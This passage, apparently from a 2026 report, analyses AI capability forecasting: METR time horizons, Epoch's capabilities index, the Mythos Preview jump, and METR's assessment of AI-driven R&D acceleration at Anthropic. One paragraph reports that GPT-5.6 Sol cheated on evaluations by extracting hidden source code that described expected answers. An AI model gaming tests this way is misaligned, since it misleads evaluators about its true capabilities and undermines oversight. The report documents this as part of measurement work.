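chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),

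where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *s* is the steepness. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

When the curve is shallow, a model quite often fails tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon and sometimes completes much longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. These values give a steepness of *s* ≈ 0.56. On this curve, the model would complete about 65% of four-hour tasks and about 31% of 48-hour tasks.

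The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works by itself, and models usually finish much faster than people do. METR compares its contractors to new hires who don't know the project, so an employee familiar with the code might need far less time. The 50% success rate averages very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

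| Model | Released | ECI (confidence interval) | 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 (146.6–152.6) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |

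In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5. The gain took 13 months, a rate of about 16 points a year. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161 days), and every 89 days since 2024.

Neither series can show a small jump. The ECI interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model of 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about five months of progress at 16 points a year.

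### Measurement at the long end

The time horizon became much less precise in 2026, just as more people began to rely on it. METR's revised set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected a modelling error and lowered the figure to about 12. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate to eight hours or 20.

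METR's hardest tasks take people about 30 hours. Once a model solves some of these, METR has too few failures to estimate an upper limit. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating then made the estimates even less certain. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of competing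 models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part. Ajeya Cotra raises a deeper problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split up most projects that would take one person a year. If AI systems can do the same, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might also make progress on much larger ones, and the horizon would no longer be a very useful measure.

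The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the individual scores. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older task set and 89 days with the new one. For the same models, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so part of the growth in those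 years may be an artefact of the scale. The effect cannot explain the growth since then, from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is a little over four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months.

On 20 November 2026, METR released a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical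 arguments.

### The acceleration of 2024

Anyone who extends a straight trend line assumes that the rate of progress will stay the same. Epoch AI tested that assumption in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and curves that bend upwards, to only the early data and checked how well each predicted the following months, with six months as the main test. It then added the next data point and repeated the process.

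On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with a great deal of reinforcement learning. They started above the line for other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact rate of improvement.

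The change therefore brought a jump and faster growth at about the same time. The jump was over once the first reasoning models came out. People could foresee the faster growth only after they had noticed it, and noticing took a while. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration of the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon to October 2024.

Nobody could have identified the break when it happened. To use invented figures, if the index had been rising by 8 points a year and then by 15, the best model would have been only 3.5 points above the old trend after six months. The interval for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, is wider than that, running from 129.7 to 139.7. A forecaster needed several more models to tell a faster trend from one good release.

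A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But there was only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

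### A jump on one test

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how efficiently an AI system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. The best score at release was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

That last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the neutral software that connects any model to the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The change of harness therefore raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the difference between Opus 5 and Astra on the Standard harness.

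Over the same six months, the ECI rose by roughly 8 points, which is about its usual rate. The formula for the expected score shows how a test score can jump while the ECI rises steadily. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 159 scores about 0.2%, and a model with an ability of 167 scores 88%. If the slope is 0.1 instead, the two models score 35% and 55%. The same 8-point gain in ability therefore produces a jump only on the test with the steeper slope.

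This doesn't prove that steady progress produced the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because developers could also study the public test and train for similar puzzles. Either way, a forecaster in March could not have estimated when scores would rise. Every model was close to zero, so the scores contained almost no information about the test's difficulty or how steeply scores would rise with capability. Developers face the same obstacle when small models show no sign of an ability. The first useful score, 30%, came only about six weeks before 62.7%.

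According to Live Science, the foundation does not consider a high score proof of general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. This jump may therefore matter little for a deployment decision. But if a dangerous ability followed the same course, researchers who waited for the first clear sign would have only weeks to study it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

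The most disputed release of 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and kept from the general public. It came two months after Opus 4.6 and was much better at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic scored the model on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes internal benchmarks, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

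Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that progress jumped with Mythos Preview, which lies above the nearly straight line formed by Anthropic's earlier models. The estimated speedup depends on which model starts the new trend. If the trend starts at Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts at Opus 4.6, progress sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The title refers to the higher estimate, since two months at 4.28 times the usual speed equals about 8.6 months of ordinary progress.

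The same article estimates the scores from Anthropic's chart at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old rate, that eight-point gain would take only six months. The higher figure also depends heavily on the time between two releases. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the factor would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.28.

The jump largely disappears on Epoch AI's own scale. Todd reports outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on the trend that began in 2024, and the AI critic Gary Marcus also thought it was close to that trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks, while scores at the top of Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. But the evidence that the model is on trend is thin, because Epoch AI had not published a score at the time. The technology writer Ramez Naam instead used a Claude model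 to convert Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, and Forecasting AI Futures found that the converted score of at least one older model did not match its public score.

Both readings can be right, because Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so a release could be a large step for Anthropic and an ordinary one for the industry. For decisions about Anthropic's model, the comparison with the company's own earlier models is more relevant, since staff who had studied Opus 4.6 faced a much more capable successor two months later.

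The jump is hardest to dismiss in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview exceeded the trends in the institute's own cyber tests. Those tests are independent of Anthropic and measure the ability that worried people most about this model.

Todd also wrote that an 80% time horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview would confirm that six months of progress had happened in two. METR's chart, reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at four hours. That is below Todd's mark but four times Opus 4.6's one hour, so the model was still well ahead of a trend in which the horizon doubles every few months. Forecasts of the 50% horizon can't be checked. Todd predicted about 40 hours and Forecasting AI Futures 87, but METR could only place the model at 16 hours or more, the range its own warning covers.

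Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. This suggests that Mythos Preview was a jump rather than the start of a faster trend. It fits one of Todd's two preferred explanations, that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. The other is chance. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so it may have been about five times as large, and a company can't make such an increase every two months.

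By November, there were more models to compare. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change in the speed of progress. METR's published scores for unreleased models make that harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) informally reworks the same chart and fits a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Epoch AI found the same pattern for reasoning models, but this result depends on one company's index and one person's choice of lines.

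### The view from January 2026

For a forecaster in January 2026, the latest point on METR's chart was Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes in November 2025. The table projects forward from that point using METR's slowest and fastest doubling times.

| Date | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February (Opus 4.6) | 6.9 hours | 9.4 hours | About 12 hours |
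| 7 April (Mythos Preview) | 8.6 hours | 15 hours | 16 hours or more |
| 26 June (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11 hours | 28 hours | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| 31 December | 22 hours | 122 hours | – |

Both forecasts for February lie within the measurement's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The faster trend's forecast for April is close to METR's lower limit for Mythos Preview, so anyone who trusted the recent trend had no reason to be surprised that a released model reached 16 hours by then. The long trend's forecast was wrong by almost a factor of two within five months of the starting point. By the end of the year, the two forecasts differ by more than a factor of five.

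The ECI did better. The best score at the start of the year was Gemini 3 Pro's 154, from November. Adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for early September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167, a difference of roughly three weeks of progress. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch AI revises its scores slightly as it adds benchmarks, but an error of several months would have shown.

### Forecasts that were too low

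On 14 January, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about half her median. The model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them in every attempt. With ten months of the year left, Cotra wrote that her forecast looked much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still measurable.

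In Planned Obsolescence, she explains how she made the error. She started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which fitted the data since 2019, and added a little in case recent progress was faster. Starting from five hours in January, the long-run rate gives about 16 hours by December, the rate since 2024 gives about 43, and the rate during 2025 alone gives 54. All three rates were available when she made the forecast. She concluded that she should have relied on the previous year's trend rather than the seven-year one.

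That rule works when growth is speeding up, but it would mislead a forecaster after a temporary burst. A forecaster who applied it to Anthropic's index in April 2026 would have extended a line through Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 would have proved the forecast wrong nine days later.

Other forecasters shared Cotra's caution. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a large panel of AI experts, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Specialists close to the companies also underestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies how far AI speeds up AI research, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's report on Anthropic in November estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, with a range from about 1.3 to 3.

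### Forecasts that were too high

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people. The project relied heavily on METR's data series, which it called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In the scenario, by late 2026 AI systems can complete software tasks that take people months.

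In November 2026, Naam compared this with records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. On real research tasks, he found 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates converted from the ECI to METR's horizon were 33 and 41 times as long. The *AI 2027* figures were more than 100 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while real work depends on other people and on goals that change. Experts also finish familiar work faster than METR's contractors would, and Naam writes that people had expected this to create a gap of up to a factor of ten. His figure for OpenAI also includes his own correction for unclear instructions and faulty tools. So his comparison is strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of real work, but weaker evidence that progress on METR's own tasks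 was slower than reported.

Measured growth also depends on the success rate required. Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than in the forecasts. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. If success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, a model can get much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones to reach 80%.

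The relevant success rate depends on how the AI will be used. Someone trying to break into a computer network may accept a tool that works half the time, because failed attempts often have few consequences. A hospital would need a success rate far above 80%. Forecasters who follow only the 50% horizon will therefore expect many benefits too early, while relying only on the 80% horizon may lead them to recognise some risks too late.

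*AI 2027* was too cautious, however, about the pace of AI research. thezvi points out that, by METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic doubled in speed several months earlier than the scenario predicted. The same forecast could thus underestimate the pace of research while overestimating growth in the length of real tasks AI can complete.

### Dates that move

Forecasters have repeatedly changed their predicted dates. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress that would follow if AI took over AI research) would happen in 2027 "after all", which suggests that he had come to expect it later. The magazine notes that most people in the field who worry about extreme risks still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

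Small changes in the estimated rate move these dates a long way. Growing from a horizon of five hours to one of 1,000 hours, about half a working year, requires 7.6 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings take at each of METR's three rates.

| Doubling time | Time from 5 to 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.1 years |
| 131 days | 2.7 years |
| 89 days | 1.9 years |

A forecaster who starts to trust the more recent rates brings the date forward by more than two years, even if no new model has come out. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that much of the November change in forecasts happened this way. People had the companies' own statements for months but revised their dates only when METR published its report.

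The number of people who revised their forecasts at around the same time is weak evidence that the new dates are right, because most were reacting to one report, and Anthropic had redacted the report's most important data. The best-known forecasters also belong to a small community and know one another well, according to Mother Jones. Cotra and Christiano, whose forecasts were among the most widely quoted, are married.

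### The general level and the particular ability

Forecasts of the general level of capability have been reasonably accurate. The September forecast from the ECI was about one point too low. Naam reports that five points on the ECI have roughly matched one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If a study team's forecast missed by five points, or about four months, models would complete tasks about twice or half as long as the team had planned for. The team could allow for that by preparing harder and easier versions of its tasks.

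Particular abilities vary widely around that level, even within one company and one kind of job. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded by themselves at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The gaps also change with what developers choose to train. Abilities that a computer can grade have improved fastest since 2024, so forecasters have some idea which abilities to watch, but they can't predict the month in which a model will become good enough to matter.

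In January 2026, a research team could have planned a study for models about 12 points stronger by September. But the index would not have shown the team which abilities to study first. Computer break-ins needed early study because Mythos Preview was ahead of the institute's trends in that area by April, while research judgement could wait because METR's staff still found no use for the models' evaluation designs in November.

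## Evidence from inside AI companies that development is speeding up

Outside forecasters have to infer the pace of development from released models. AI companies also know how their unreleased models score, how much computing power each one took, and how much their staff rely on AI. Their records can help show whether AI has begun to shorten the time it takes to build better AI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine such records for 11 weeks.

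### How AI could speed up AI research

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress could instead slow down, even if AI took over AI research completely, when each improvement is harder to find than the last.

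The model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computation to reach the same capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. Past improvements use up the easiest ideas, which makes new ones harder to find, but they also produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find them.

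Cunningham and colleagues express these effects as elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% increase in one quantity raises another by 0.5%. Progress speeds up by itself, without extra staff or chips, if

self-feedback + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

Self-feedback is the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements. Economists find that self-feedback is well below 1 in older industries, from farming to semiconductors.

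Suppose that self-feedback is 0.4 and that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. The table shows what happens as AI becomes more useful in research. The values are invented, and the last column assumes that human research effort grows at a constant rate.

| Effect of capability on research | Sum | Time for each doubling of efficiency, with fixed staff and chips | Long-run pace with growing effort |
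|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 32% longer than the last | Baseline |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | Twice the baseline |
| 1.4 | 1.1 | 7% shorter than the last | Keeps rising |

AI can therefore double the pace of progress without making it self-sustaining. A company whose sum rises from 0.6 to 0.8 would eventually progress twice as fast, but only while it kept adding researchers. Someone planning a year-long study would have the same difficulty whether or not progress was self-sustaining, because the models would arrive sooner than planned.

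Several shortages could weaken the loop. AI agents may write code well but choose experiments badly, in which case human judgement would limit progress. Researchers and the agents that help them need chips to test ideas, and the company needs chips to train its next model. A lack of electricity or capital could limit the supply of chips. High-quality data could also run short, although some economists think most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of existing data.

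Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the ECI would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They describe the calculation as rough. They also think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

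### Why faster researchers don't speed up progress equally

A researcher who works ten times as fast does not make a company's models improve ten times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. She did not take part in METR's assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted report.

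Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training computation. If each contributes half and computation keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, doubling research output without more chips takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that after several months of accelerated progress, AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to keep overall progress at twice its earlier pace. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days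 for every day that passes for everyone else, which would help more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher, because the colleagues would have to coordinate.

Thomas Kwa, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, started from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then used a formula from Greenblatt,

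overall speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computation)^0.45.

With computation unchanged, a labour speed-up of 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of 1.77. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour speed-up of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate of the labour speed-up needed is much lower than Cotra's, mainly because his formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the share of progress that comes from training computation.

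The amount of code produced may also overstate the speed-up, because AI can write longer code for the same job and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as human code, a figure that Kwa calls sketchy, the estimated labour speed-up falls to around 2. Kwa still thinks the true speed-up is probably above 2, but says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

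Staff's own estimates are less reliable. In a METR trial with open-source programmers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI explained part of that error, and the tools have since improved greatly. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times but a median gain in the value of people's work of only 1.4 to 2 times. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that this was very unlikely to mean that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

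### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might stop it.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training computation, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. It interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two researchers it considered best informed about measuring the acceleration. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items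 as too sensitive.

The main public result is METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this estimate partly on the interviews and on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR's staff disagreed about the estimate, although most of those on the project accepted it.

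METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of computation was growing no faster than before. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. The acceleration began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

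*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI assistance. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from people using it as an assistant, because it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Staff described early signs that this might soon change.

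In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's estimate of what a doubling would require, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

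METR also found no convincing evidence that limits in algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments, or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Without such limits, better models could speed up the work further. If the pace kept doubling, progress that once took two years would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration but did not predict this sequence, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% suggests that AI alone could not yet sustain it.

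### What the unreleased models added

METR's estimate includes three recent models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models are code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training ended in July, August–September and September–October.

Anthropic had already published an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend because, as thezvi argues, they rule out the possibility that a single jump at Mythos Preview explains all of the acceleration.

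In October 2026, only Anthropic's staff and the METR team could see the strongest evidence that the trend had become steeper, so independent researchers could not use it to plan a trial around the next model. Public models may also be a poor guide to what AI does inside a company. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies can run their models with vastly more computation than customers can afford, so they get more out of the same model.

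Even with access to the data, Anthropic could be slow to notice an acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. Part of the problem is that benchmark scores arrive late. A better training method affects the trend only after staff have used it in a training run and tested the finished model.

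AI can change quickly even during a single study. Model 3 finished training during METR's study, and Model 4 probably did too. At twice the earlier pace, 11 weeks bring as much progress as 22 weeks did before.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published estimates of how much development was speeding up rose during 2026. In April, it wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. thezvi recalls that its estimate in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5 times, which does not exclude a doubling.

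METR thought the August report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some of the difference between a "doubling" and "no doubling" comes from the definitions. METR's 1.9 is the ratio of benchmark progress in two periods, whatever caused the change. Anthropic also considers whether AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change, and it compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose by an average of 15 points a year before October 2025, including a sustained period when it rose by 18 a year, and now rises by 28.5 a year. Current progress would be 1.9 times the earlier average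 but only about 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate.

A measure limited to AI's contribution can also miss acceleration from other causes. This matters because a team running a year-long study has to keep up with the total pace of research. Kwa gives the example of a company whose computation grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, AI has doubled the pace of research, but with the extra computation the total pace is about 5.1 times as high. That figure leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so actual progress would probably speed up less.

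On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's rate of progress.

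### How far the estimate moves

The factor of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the scores. Lorica reports that other ways of treating the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez says almost every version gave a factor near 2. When METR included other companies' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its rivals might have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

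The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, by a different argument. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and once he allowed for that gain, the rest of the line was much less steep. METR's finding that training computation had not begun to grow faster does not fully rule out his explanation, since one unusually large run can improve one model even if the overall trend in computation stays the same. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were the part Anthropic had let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but checking it against public data convinced him.

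METR lists several reasons it might be overstating the acceleration, including that the earlier years may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A slow baseline would make the acceleration look larger, but it wouldn't change how fast models are improving now. For a study that starts now, the current rate of progress matters more than the comparison with 2024.

The table shows how much lead time each factor would leave for a warning that used to come 12 months before a capability reached the level that matters. The figures assume a constant pace after the acceleration.

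| Estimate | Acceleration | Lead time that was 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 10.9 months |
| Ord's reading; METR's with other companies' models | 1.4 | 8.6 months |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 7.1 months |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 6.3 months (4.3–8.0) |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) | 6 months (4.0–9.2) |

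Even at a factor of 1.4, a ten-month study that would once have finished in time would now finish too late. A three-month study would finish in time at every value in the table. The dispute over the exact factor therefore matters most for studies that take about four to eleven months.

### Tasks outside the benchmarks

Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, where progress may be faster than in other work. METR gives this as another reason the index could be overstating the acceleration.

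Naam found that OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real research tasks grew slowly, which makes the objection more concrete. His data don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because they come from a different company and measure reliability. But they show why a doubling on benchmarks may not double the amount of useful research.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow from broad capabilities, allowing for the possibility that AI becomes very good at finding algorithmic improvements while improving much more slowly at other economically valuable work. Researchers might then need to study misuse quickly for one skill, such as breaking into computers, while the benefits to hospitals or schools changed little from one model to the next. The narrow improvement could also stop if some kinds of algorithmic progress required broader abilities.

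The index can also understate how much progress has sped up. METR notes that growth in models' mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which an average over a year would partly hide.

### Evidence the public cannot check

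METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The removed material included much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of possible limits. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Outsiders can examine the benchmark estimate, but they cannot tell whether the removed evidence justifies moving from Ord's 1.4 to METR's 2.

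McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second reason makes independent study difficult, because the details that would best explain an acceleration are also the most useful to competitors.

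METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. These arrangements make it less likely that Anthropic shaped the conclusions, but they are no substitute for a second team analyzing the same data. Several of the best-known analyses also come from people close to METR. Cotra and Kwa work there, as does Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the economic model. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among unconnected groups.

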